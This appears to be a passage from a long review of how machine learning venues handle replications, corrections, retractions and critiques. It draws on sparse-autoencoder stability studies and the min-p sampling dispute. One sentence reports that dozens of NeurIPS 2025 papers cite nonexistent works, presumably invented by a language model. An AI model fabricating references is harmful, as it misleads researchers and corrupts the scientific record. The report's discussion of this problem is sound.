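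To show that this can happen in training, they built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also closely approximated those of other SAEs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

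By their measure, the unstable features occupied a subspace of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, or 59% to 65%. A subspace that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of randomly chosen directions, so some of the agreement between seeds is expected by chance. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature arises from a different choice of axes.

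Their random control is more decisive. Heap and colleagues had shown that SAEs trained on random transformers can score well on automatic interpretability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and also found that high scores were possible, but almost no features were stable across seeds. Seed stability can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones when the interpretability score doesn't. Stable features can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake with every seed.

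### Similar scores, different features

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were often close to those of the 500-million-token versions. Automatic interpretability scores were sometimes better with less data.

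They then compared the features themselves, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE design | Tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared, with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
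| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Having the same partner in both matchings is a weak sign of agreement. In one such pair, the smaller SAE's feature was about medical topics and its partner was about mathematical expressions and code. So two SAEs can perform alike on standard tests and still have features for different concepts, which is a good reason to check any individual feature before basing a claim on it.

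The low percentages are harder to interpret because two SAEs with different seeds might not agree even with unlimited data. The 29% figure is close to the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama with no difference in data. The table doesn't compare two full-size runs, which would show how much agreement was possible.

The runs may also not have been independent. In two of the paper's three worked examples, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs (2,782 in one example and 1,507 in the other), which is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, the experiment isolates the effect of data, as intended, but independent runs would probably share even fewer features.

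The amount of training may have changed along with the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million tokens last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If they did use each activation only once, the SAEs trained on the fewest tokens also trained for far fewer steps, and either difference could explain why their features hadn't settled.

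### Where a replication can appear

Studies like that of Dotsinski and colleagues rarely offer a new method or a record score, so they are hard to publish at conferences that reward novelty. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge exists to give them a venue. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Joelle Pineau launched the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small community experiment. The early editions published through ReScience, a journal for replications in computational science, and the challenge moved to TMLR in 2023. University courses built their teaching around it, including one at the University of Amsterdam, where Dotsinski and colleagues worked.

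TMLR also gives some accepted papers a Reproducibility Certification. In May 2026 it certified a study revisiting a method that protects portraits from malicious editing (TMLR, 2026). The label covers more than replications, so counting certified papers would overstate the number of replications. Within a month TMLR had also certified a survey of robotics datasets and a paper on planting backdoors in the image model CLIP, though the paper's title doesn't suggest a replication.

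In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS for the first time. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets these conditions:

- TMLR must accept the paper first, with at most minor revisions, by 30 September 2026. A committee then checks only whether it suits the track.
- The work under study must have appeared at a leading machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later.
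- Confirmations, partial replications and failures are all welcome.
- Authors present the paper at the NeurIPS meeting in Sydney, but it stays out of the NeurIPS proceedings and remains a TMLR publication.

Under the date limit, a replication of AxBench or of Paulo and Belrose's seed experiments would qualify, but a replication of Makelov and colleagues' ICLR 2024 paper would not. Neither would Dotsinski and colleagues' study of a 2024 paper. Read literally, the second condition also excludes replications of results that exist only as blog posts or company research pages. Replications that don't qualify can still be submitted to TMLR itself.

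The organisers say the most insightful submissions tested claims in new settings and found something new. Praising extensions is a sensible way to attract effort, but it may lead authors to put less into plain reruns. Dotsinski and colleagues found the faulty filter by checking the original data before they extended the work.

NeurIPS scheduled the announcement of the new track's accepted papers for 7 October 2026. No paper can be in both this track and the separate Journal Track. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 Journal Track papers, including one on how input variation affects circuit discovery, but the list doesn't show how many interpretability replications the new track accepted.

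In the summer, Hugging Face ran a faster and less formal experiment with AlphaXiv. *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every ICML 2026 paper, including the SAE papers by Korznikov and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues. By the time it closed on 2 August, participants could earn two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a toy-scale reproduction, according to Hugging Face. Giving equal credit for falsification removes one reason to hide a failure. But an agent that fully reproduced Ortu and colleagues' Pythia measurements could have earned two points without detecting that they don't support the claim about the subject position.

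## Comments, corrections and retractions: what the venues' rules allow

Dotsinski and colleagues found that nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts in Ortu and colleagues' study failed that study's own selection rule, and they reported the problem in a separate paper. Readers of the original study won't learn about it unless someone adds a notice there, and who can add one, if anyone, depends on the venue.

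A comment puts a critic's view next to a paper without changing it. A correction changes the paper or attaches a note to it, and a retraction marks it as unreliable. The most detailed definitions come from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the main language-processing conferences, which holds both papers in the dispute over attention weights. Its *Requesting Corrections* (2025) defines an *erratum* as a short note to read alongside the original and a *revision* as a full replacement text. The Anthology reserves retraction for serious errors that authors can't repair and that drastically affect the findings. It removes a paper only in rare cases such as plagiarism or fraud.

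### The written rules

ICLR's current rules are in its author guidelines for 2027. NeurIPS has a *Main Track Handbook* (2026) and a separate policy, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024). ICML publishes author instructions for 2026, and its accepted papers go to PMLR, a proceedings series that also publishes papers from other conferences. PMLR covers mistakes found after publication in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research Frequently Asked Questions*. The journal TMLR, which published Dotsinski and colleagues' replication, gives its rules in *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*.

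In the table, "not stated" means that none of these documents contains such a rule. A venue may still have an informal practice or a rule in another document.

| Venue and date of its rules | Outside comments: who, where, how long | Corrections after publication | Who can order a retraction | Must the authors be told, and may they answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, for 2027 | anyone logged in to OpenReview, signed, 29 October to 11 November 2026; on accepted papers, not stated | not stated | not stated | authors may answer comments in the same two weeks |
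| NeurIPS, 2026 handbook and 2024 policy | not stated | minor changes by the authors, shortly after the conference | NeurIPS can revoke publication for ethics violations or failure to present; for honest error, not stated | under the 2024 policy, the accused may appeal before a sanction |
| ICML, 2026 | not stated | changes by the authors, until a deadline after the conference | not stated | not stated |
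| PMLR, undated | not stated | changes to the PDF, with the volume editor's permission | not stated | not stated |
| TMLR, undated (copyright 2026) | the public may volunteer to review; on published papers, not stated | changes through the editors-in-chief, with a public notice | the authors, with the editors' confirmation, or the editors-in-chief, even for honest error | all authors hear of a retraction that an author requests; otherwise TMLR follows outside guidelines |
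| ACL Anthology, 2 August 2025 | not stated | erratum or revision, shown beside the original | requests go to the Anthology's director; who decides, not stated | not stated |

### When outsiders can comment

ICLR is the only one of the three large machine learning conferences that lets any outsider comment on a paper. Commenters must sign their names, although the official reviewers stay anonymous. The authors can reply and revise the paper during the two-week comment period.

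But ICLR announces its decisions on 9 December 2026, four weeks after the discussion closes. The comments are therefore about submissions, and a critic who first reads a paper because ICLR accepted it is too late to comment. Comments made in time can also become outdated, since authors prepare their final versions the following February. ICLR promises that comments on rejected papers will stay on OpenReview. Comments on accepted papers presumably stay too, but ICLR doesn't say so in its guidelines.

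A venue can also close public discussion early. In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors and reviewers for over ten thousand ICLR submissions. According to ICLR (2025), someone then posted public comments on 600 papers to identify their reviewers. ICLR deleted those comments and froze public commenting. The freeze was a reasonable response to harassment, but it also prevented people from posting scientific objections.

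ICML keeps submissions private during review, so outsiders can't comment on them. Both ICML and NeurIPS later publish the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' answers. A critic can read these to see whether a reviewer already raised the same objection, but no rule in the table allows the critic to add to them.

TMLR submissions are public during review, and members of the public can offer to review one, though the action editor (the editor in charge of that paper) may turn them down. The TMLR code of conduct lists "public commentators" as participants in the journal. Neither the code nor the journal's description of its review process says whether they can comment on a published paper, or how long a comment would stay up.

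### How a correction reaches the reader

NeurIPS allows minor changes only for a "short period of time after the conference" and mentions no later corrections. ICML is more lenient and lets authors revise the final version in response to conference feedback. After the revision deadline, the latest version goes to PMLR. ICML also publishes the original submission on OpenReview, so readers can compare the two.

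PMLR runs its series on GitHub, a site for storing and editing shared files, where anyone with an account can propose a fix to a misspelt name or a wrong abstract after publication. Changing the PDF requires the volume editor's permission, and whoever proposes the change must say who gave permission and in what circumstances. People who suggest fixes to one 2022 PMLR volume, not an ICML one, are asked to justify them. GitHub records each edit, but PMLR's instructions don't call for a notice on the paper's page, so a reader could download a corrected paper without knowing that earlier citations refer to a different text.

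TMLR allows changes to a paper's final version only in exceptional circumstances. Authors who want to make a change must explain to the editors-in-chief why they didn't make it before publication. The editors-in-chief can ask the paper's action editor whether the change is appropriate or whether it calls for a retraction or a new paper. Authors should list significant changes in a section at the end of the paper headed "Post-Publication Changes". The editors-in-chief also post a public comment describing these changes, and OpenReview keeps the full revision history.

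The ACL Anthology likewise leaves the original in place. To request a revision, someone attaches the new PDF to a GitHub form and includes a short, neutral summary of the changes, and the Anthology then displays that summary. It tries to process requests within four weeks but doesn't guarantee this. The Anthology can't currently rebuild the combined file of a whole conference's papers, so that file will still contain only the uncorrected text. It doesn't state in its rules whether anyone checks that a revision is scientifically correct.

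The Anthology loosely follows a policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research. The policy (ACM, 2018) requires that every change to a published work, and the reason for it, be clearly communicated, and that both the original version and the change be accessible. TMLR comes closest to this standard. PMLR records its changes, but where few readers will look.

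### When a venue can retract

Only TMLR's rules plainly let the editors retract a paper over an honest mistake. The editors can retract a paper if its findings are wrong, whether through misconduct or error, and they attach a notice to it on OpenReview. An author can also request a retraction. The editors then review the author's statement and contact all the co-authors. When the editors act on their own, they follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals. TMLR's own rules don't specify whether the editors must hear from the authors before retracting a paper.

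When a paper is retracted, the ACL Anthology marks every page "RETRACTED", strikes through the title, removes the paper from its authors' pages and stops supplying a citation file for it. The Anthology is less clear about how retractions are decided. *Requesting Corrections* tells people to write to the Anthology's director and adds that the conference chairs or journal editors are often involved.

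NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status for violating its code of ethics, even after the conference. It can also do so if no author registers and presents the paper in person. The handbook has no such rule for a paper whose main result turns out to be wrong.

NeurIPS could probably revoke a paper for fabricated results, because its 2024 policy counts as part of the code of ethics, but it doesn't say so directly. The policy defines falsification as intentional misrepresentation of results, data or references. The program chairs investigate and recommend a sanction, the board decides by majority vote, and the accused can appeal. The listed sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban. They don't explicitly include retraction, but the list ends with any other action NeurIPS considers appropriate.

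An independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers that cite one or more nonexistent works, presumably invented by a language model. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman asked whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. The 2026 handbook says that invented references violate the NeurIPS code of conduct, but it doesn't specify which remedy applies.

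### The complaint that conferences have no remedy

In a position paper that NeurIPS published in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest machine learning conferences lack ways to attach corrections and that nothing can compel authors to withdraw a paper. The conferences' documents support most of this. None of the three conferences states a way to attach an erratum or a procedure for retracting a paper over an honest mistake.

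Two parts of the statement need qualifying. ICML authors can correct the published PDF in the proceedings through PMLR if the volume editor agrees, though this isn't an attached erratum. The claim about withdrawal is also too strong for NeurIPS, which can revoke a paper's status against its authors' wishes. Schaeffer and colleagues based that claim on NeurIPS's 2025 guides for reviewers and area chairs, but the power to revoke appears in the 2026 handbook's rules on ethics and attendance.

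The paper correctly describes ICLR's public comments as the nearest thing to an official place for outside criticism. If anything, that description is generous, because the 2027 comment period ends before any papers are accepted. The abstract's claim that conferences don't offer "robust processes" for correcting errors fits the evidence better than the introduction's claim that there is "no official mechanism".

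They also point out that journals commonly have a standard way to submit a critical comment on a published paper. TMLR has the strongest powers of correction of these venues, but its rules describe no such format for a critic and an author to air a disagreement.

### Two publications that printed the comments

Two online publications outside the conferences have shown what such a place could look like. One was Distill, a peer-reviewed web journal, which in 2019 organised a discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" by Ilyas and colleagues. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with tiny changes that make a classifier get it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they rely on patterns that help to predict the correct answer but that people don't notice.

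Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six comments together with the original authors' responses. In one comment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't seem to contain any useful patterns and called them "just bugs". The original authors accepted that such examples exist, but replied that their main claim required only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns.

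The arrangement had limits. The original paper appeared at NeurIPS, so the discussion was on a different site from the official version. The arrangement also depended on editors willing to find commenters and manage the exchange, and Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus in 2021.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for the company's interpretability research, adopted a similar idea in 2022. Elhage and colleagues' "Toy Models of Superposition" studies how small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Before publishing it, the team invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had discussed early results. The comments appear at the end of the article, some with the team's responses. Several commenters report reproducing some of the main plots, which is evidence that the results don't depend on one team's code.

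Here the comments are on the same page as the paper, so readers have both at hand. But the authors chose the commenters, and the comments date from the time of publication. An uninvited critic who found a flaw a year later would have no right to add a comment. Distill's discussion was more independent because the journal's editors organised it, but participation was still by invitation. Both are good models for displaying criticism, but weaker models for choosing which critics to include.

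### What a new arXiv version corrects

Most of the disputed papers are also on arXiv, which numbers each version of a preprint. A link without a version number leads to the latest version, and the earlier ones remain available. If the authors withdraw the paper, arXiv marks it as withdrawn but keeps the earlier versions.

Revising a preprint works well for correcting what future readers see. Jain and Wallace revised their preprint on attention, and Korznikov and colleagues softened their conclusion about SAEs in theirs. Neither group needed an editor's permission.

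It leaves several other things uncorrected:

- Correcting the preprint doesn't change the proceedings, and correcting the proceedings doesn't change the preprint.
- No reviewer has to check the new version. Authors can fix an error, add one, or soften a claim without anybody judging the change.
- Authors can describe their changes in a comment field, but they needn't do so in any detail. A reader may have to compare two PDFs to find out that a conclusion has changed.
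- Papers that cited the first version keep citing it. A critique can also seem to attack claims that the paper no longer makes, unless the critic gives the version number.
- Only the authors can replace their paper. A critic can post a separate preprint, but arXiv won't print it as a comment on the original.

The latest preprint isn't always the best text either, as the two versions of the subspace patching paper show.

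### One critic at each venue

Suppose a published interpretability paper claims that four attention heads make up the circuit for some task. A critic reruns the code and finds that a bug put a quarter of the patches into the wrong layer. With the bug fixed, only two of the heads matter. There is no sign of misconduct. The critic rightly writes to the authors first, and what happens next depends on their answer and on where the paper appeared.

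At **ICLR**, a critic who found the bug during the two-week discussion could report it on OpenReview, and the authors could fix the paper before the decision. After acceptance, authors who agreed could still fix the bug in the final version, which they prepare from mid-February. The guidelines don't give either of them a way to correct the paper after that version is published. Makelov and colleagues' ICLR paper has a smaller error of this kind, the caption that reverses the meaning of 100%. A one-line erratum would fix it, but ICLR's rules don't mention errata.

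At **NeurIPS**, willing authors could correct the paper if the critic contacted them soon after the conference and the change counted as minor. Losing half of the circuit probably wouldn't count as minor. A complaint to the ethics hotline would be inappropriate because the mistake was honest. The critic's remaining option is to submit a new paper. The main track has a category for negative results, though NeurIPS warns that the bar will be high. The reproducibility track could also work if the original paper is recent enough. The position track is a poor fit because NeurIPS, in its 2026 call for position papers, asks for arguments about what researchers should do and says it may reject a paper that belongs in another track.

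At **ICML**, the authors could make the change before the revision deadline. After that, they could ask the PMLR volume editor for permission to replace the PDF. The critic could also write to the editor or propose the change on GitHub, but the editor doesn't have to respond. If the authors deny that there is a bug, there is no rule for who decides.

At **TMLR**, the critic can write to the editors-in-chief, who can act even if the authors object. They could accept a corrected version that lists the changes, or retract the paper if the finding no longer holds. The rules don't require them to investigate an outsider's report or publish it. The critic could also submit a replication to TMLR as a separate paper.

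At an **ACL** conference, authors who agree to a correction can have an erratum or revision on the paper's page within weeks. This is the easiest of the five routes for correcting an honest mistake. If the authors refuse, the critic can write to the Anthology's director about a retraction, but that requires an unrecoverable error, and a paper that is right about two of four heads may not qualify. The Anthology has no stated way to display the critic's own account.

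Now suppose the code has no bug, and the critic accepts every number but shows that the same method finds an equally convincing circuit in a network with random weights. The authors reply that their claim was only about the trained network. There is nothing to correct, and TMLR's power to retract erroneous findings doesn't obviously apply, because the two sides disagree about what the findings mean. Most of the exchanges over DAS, sparse autoencoders and attention were disagreements of this sort. The critic needs a comment with a reply attached, but none of the five venues has a stated procedure for adding one to a published paper.

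## The proposed refutations track and the evidence on whether critiques reach readers

In their position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge papers that dispute published machine learning research. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, much as journals do with errata.

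### What the track would accept

The track would take failed reproductions and papers that challenge an assumption, an experiment, an analysis or the interpretation of a result. Researchers could also criticise their own work. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer their name for the track to "Reproducibility" because an experiment can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. Their main example is model collapse, the prediction that generative models will quickly degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. The papers that made this prediction trained each new model only on data from the previous model. When other researchers used a mixture of real and synthetic data, they found little or no degradation. Rerunning the original experiments would have reproduced the results without showing how much they depended on that choice of data.

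Many interpretability disputes are of this kind, including the one over subspace patching, where both sides got nearly the same numbers.

Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- The critique is rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check.
- It concerns something central to the original paper. Reviewers should reject a submission that only complains about attribution or picks at minor details.
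- It is constructive and professional, and criticises the research rather than the people.
- It is significant, which depends on how influential the criticised work is and how far the critique changes the field's understanding.

The last criterion would count against a study like the one by Dotsinski and colleagues, who found a faulty filter but confirmed most of the original results. The attribution rule might exclude one of the position paper's own examples, co-author Francesco Orabona's complaint that the core contribution of an award-winning ICML paper was already eight years old.

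The role of the criticised authors is the least settled part of the proposal. Reviewers would check that these authors know about the objections and have had a chance to respond. The authors could also answer during the review, perhaps over several rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues don't say whether the authors would have a vote. They also don't say whether the conference would publish the authors' answer beside the critique, so readers might see only the critic's side.

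The links could also be hard to arrange. NeurIPS controls its own pages, but it would need ICLR's cooperation to put a link on an ICLR paper. The proposal says only that NeurIPS could use its position to push for such links.

### Anecdotes and their limits

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of their observations come from community anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques after publication is scarce. They add that each anecdote probably has two sides.

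Some of the stories are still informative. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning texts into vectors, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but a reader has to piece this together from comments on several websites. In another case, a researcher found that a paper had compared its new training algorithm with a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, believing the field wouldn't value a publication about it.

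These cases show that corrections can be hard to find, but not how often that happens. The selection also reflects who wrote the paper, since its co-authors are among the critics in three of its five main examples of contested research.

### A sample critique of min-p

Three of the co-authors released an example of what a submission might look like. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examines one of the few papers that ICLR chose for oral presentation in 2025. That paper isn't about interpretability, but the arguments about baselines and tuning are similar to those over SAEs.

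The criticised paper is *Turning Up the Heat*, in which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduce min-p, a rule for choosing the next token when a language model writes. The usual choice is random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens those probabilities, which makes the text more varied but also lets in more bad tokens. Min-p discards every token whose probability falls below a fraction of the most likely token's:

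$$\text{keep } v \text{ if } P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_u P(u).$$

For example, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 3, the model gives "light" 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. If $p_{\text{base}}$ is 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. The main alternative, top-p, adds tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities reach a fixed total. With a total of 90%, it keeps "water" and many less likely words.

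Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text. The three critics disputed all of their evidence, and met them twice before releasing the critique in June 2025. By then Nguyen and colleagues had revised their own preprint, which thanks Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions. It is the nearest thing to a reply:

| Evidence | Objection | Revised preprint |
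|---|---|---|
| human ratings | omitted the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the data | adds the scores and a second study |
| raters' written comments | more raters preferred ordinary sampling than min-p | says only that views varied |
| ratings by a language model | gave the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p | gives the higher score for both |
| benchmarks | min-p has no general advantage when every method gets equal tuning | keeps the claim and defends comparing methods at fixed temperatures |
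| adoption | 54,000 code repositories and 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks) came from a text search with many false matches | drops both figures and cites the popularity of software that includes min-p |

The adoption figures mattered because, according to the critique, three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised min-p's adoption. The critics added up the stars of the leading language-model repositories and got about 453,000, less than half the claimed total.

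Nguyen and colleagues still say in the revised preprint that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, that the second human study reinforced this, and that other developers have independently replicated some of the benchmark results. The critics think the second study counts against min-p, because its advantages appeared only in conditions where scores were lower overall.

### Who is right about min-p

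The original paper said that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p with human raters, and in the revised table min-p's average is higher in all 12 comparisons. The critics looked only at the six comparisons in the higher-diversity setting, and tested min-p against both top-p and ordinary sampling there. Min-p also had the higher average in all 12 of those tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and in only one after correction for multiple tests.

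The data consistently show small advantages for min-p, but most are too small to establish individually. The critics' conclusion that min-p "did not outperform" the baselines goes too far, since a difference can be real without being statistically significant. But the agreement between comparisons provides less evidence than independent results would, because the same people rated a single set of three stories for each setting, and one lucky set could raise both the quality and the diversity score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other sets.

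The benchmark results depend on what one compares. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues report these accuracies for Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09% | 35.18% |
| 1.0 | 27.67% | 30.86% |
| 1.5 | 0.68% | 18.42% |

The methods' best scores are almost equal, but min-p is far ahead at temperature 1.5. The critics compared best scores, using nine models, 31 temperatures and about 6,000 hours of GPU time, and found little difference. Nguyen and colleagues compare the methods at each temperature because, they say, users often pick a particular temperature. Nobody has a good reason to pick 1.5 for maths, so the critics' comparison is more useful there. It is less decisive for creative writing, where someone might want a high temperature for variety.

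On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.55% at temperature 3 and top-p scored 0.46%. Guessing would score 25%, so min-p's higher score shows that the model still produced valid answers at that temperature, but doesn't show that it preserved its knowledge.

The critique succeeds on the adoption figures, the missing data and the claim of general superiority. It leaves open whether min-p helps at high temperatures, where the critics say the data weakly suggest a benefit. They also say that new evidence might change their conclusions.

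### What happened to the critique

The corrections to the min-p paper came through private meetings with its authors and public questions to them. In a blog post with the same title as the critique, Schaeffer (2025) says that Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores in March 2025, after review had ended. As far as he could tell, they didn't notify the reviewers. They later acknowledged some changes in an OpenReview comment that he calls misleading and incomplete. ICLR lets authors prepare a final version after acceptance, so nobody had to review the new text.

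In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) reports that the critics also contacted ICLR's program chairs, who told them to post a comment on OpenReview. He says conferences have rejected the critique more than once. For ICML 2026 the critics added a second case and a general evaluation protocol, but ICML referred the paper for an ethics review. The reviewer recommended removing or neutralising its "targeted/accusatory framing".

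Schaeffer quotes several other objections. One reviewer disliked the idea of targeting a particular paper or group. Another said that the proposed standards were already well known. Several suggested a workshop or the reproducibility challenge instead. Schaeffer answers that corrections would then appear in a less prominent place than the errors they address.

His account supports the claim that reviewers resist critiques, but he chose the quotations and the reviewers haven't given their side. The complaint about tone also has some basis. The critique calls the adoption figures "preposterous", and Schaeffer's 2026 post calls them "fabricated". The explanation from Nguyen and colleagues, a careless text search, suggests they counted badly rather than invented the figures. Reviewers for a track that required critics to be constructive might well have asked for the same changes.

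### Objections to the track

One objection is that the main tracks already publish critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2021 paper that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning and won an award. They reply that such papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers may not care about the criticised work or may have connections to it. They cite Andreas Kirsch, who had to push back against indifferent reviewers to publish a replication in TMLR. Kirsch is also a co-author of the min-p paper, which they criticise in the same argument.

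Interpretability research partly supports the objection. ICLR published the subspace patching critique and the study of SAEs on random transformers, and ICML published AxBench and the study of SAE probes. But each of these papers combines its criticism with a new test or benchmark. The reply by the developers of DAS came out as a preprint, and it contributed mainly an argument and a partial rerun. A separate track would most help papers like that reply. The published record also doesn't show how many critiques the conferences rejected.

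A refutations track might reward hostility, since a critic could earn a publication by attacking someone famous. Schaeffer and colleagues take this risk seriously and rely on their four criteria and the criticised authors' right to respond as safeguards. However, their significance criterion adds to the incentive because it favours critiques of influential papers.

The proposal for a refutations track doesn't discuss the risk to junior authors whose papers are criticised. It discusses junior researchers only as people who waste months building on flawed work. Its own sample shows why the risk to authors matters. Of the min-p paper's three lead authors, two developed it during a research fellowship and the third had no institution, while all three critics were at Stanford.

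Conflicts of interest affect both sides, since a critic may have a rival method to promote and the criticised authors have a reputation to protect. Schaeffer and colleagues worry about reviewers with ties to the original paper, but their criteria don't require critics to declare an interest.

Critiques can also be wrong. The position paper describes a refutation of a defence against adversarial examples. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The paper suggests strict standards and several rounds of discussion with the original authors, which would probably help. The min-p critics at first used one prompt format for every model, following the original authors' notebook. When those authors objected, the critics reran the experiment and found that min-p did do better on two models. Similarly, a reviewer who gave Makelov and colleagues a formal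 chance to respond might have caught the vector-length mistake in the DAS developers' reply.

Extra rounds take reviewers' time, and the proposal offers no solution to that, although it lists the shortage of qualified reviewers among the reasons why better peer review is impractical. It cites a news report of over 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, which is still a heavy load.

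The first year of the NeurIPS position paper track is a rough guide to how much work a refutations track would add. According to NeurIPS (2025), it drew nearly 700 submissions, about 3% of the main track's number, and accepted 40 of the 496 that received full consideration. A refutations track of that size would be manageable as the pilot that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. Each submission would probably take more work to review, though, because reviewers would have to understand two papers and hear from both sets of authors.

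In April 2026, ten months after the proposal appeared, Schaeffer wrote that the field still had no mechanism for self-correction. NeurIPS's new reproducibility track does part of what the proposal asks for, but its papers are not included in the proceedings, so it doesn't provide the equal standing the proposal calls for.

### What citations can show

The position paper's only figure on whether critiques reach readers comes from Distill's discussion of adversarial examples. Schaeffer and colleagues say that Preetum Nakkiran's comment has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They don't give the two citation counts or the date they checked them.

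Even with those details, the ratio would be hard to interpret. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and its critique has 20. If all 1,000 citing papers rely on the disputed claim, very few have taken the critique into account. But if only 30 rely on it and the rest cite the paper as background, the critique may have reached two thirds of the papers it affects. The original authors had also replied to Nakkiran, and readers who accepted their reply had little reason to cite his comment.

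Comparing citations before and after a critique is also unreliable, because citations can fall as a paper ages. If a paper falls from 200 citations a year to 150 while similar papers that nobody criticised fall from 200 to 140, the critique hasn't reduced its citations. A critique can even raise the count, because people who discuss the dispute cite both papers.

Raw counts would be especially misleading for the interpretability exchanges:

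- The subspace patching critique exists as a forum post, a preprint and an ICLR paper, so its citations may be split between them. Its reply had only a preprint.
- Researchers can cite AxBench because they accept its criticism of SAEs or because they use its test. The count doesn't separate the two, and the replies have had less time to collect citations.
- Jain and Wallace criticised a common way of reading attention weights rather than a single paper, so there is no original count to compare theirs with.

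A better measure would start from later papers that rely on the disputed claim, leave out those written before the critique, count how many of the rest mention the critique, and record what they say about it. Schaeffer's 2026 post contains two cases that one could examine this way. "Artificial Hivemind", which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, studied the similarity of language models' answers. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers still exceeded a similarity of 0.7. The paper concluded that even a method designed to increase diversity doesn't solve the problem and that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity.

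His objection weakens the inference about training but not the measurement. The case is also poor evidence that researchers ignore critiques, because the 2025 NeurIPS submission deadline passed before the min-p critique came out. The authors could at most have added a warning to the final version.

The second case is a better test. A paper on a method called p-less sampling appeared as a preprint in September 2025, three months after the critique, and used min-p as one of its main baselines. ICLR chose it for an oral presentation in 2026. Schaeffer argues that beating min-p proves little and that the paper repeats the problem of unequal tuning. When its authors tried more settings on one model, top-p scored 0.264 on their main measure and p-less scored 0.267. Schaeffer doesn't say whether the paper cites the critique. Someone who accepts the critique could still reasonably use min-p as a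 baseline, provided the other baselines get equal tuning.

Some critiques clearly reached the researchers who needed them. Google DeepMind's team cited the study of SAE probes when it gave SAE research a lower priority, and later work on finding a model's knowledge without labels starts from the proofs against CCS. Replies seem to have reached readers less reliably. The ICLR version of the subspace patching critique doesn't cite the reply to it. A 2026 paper that discusses the reply would count as a citation, but it describes the reply's main objection inaccurately.
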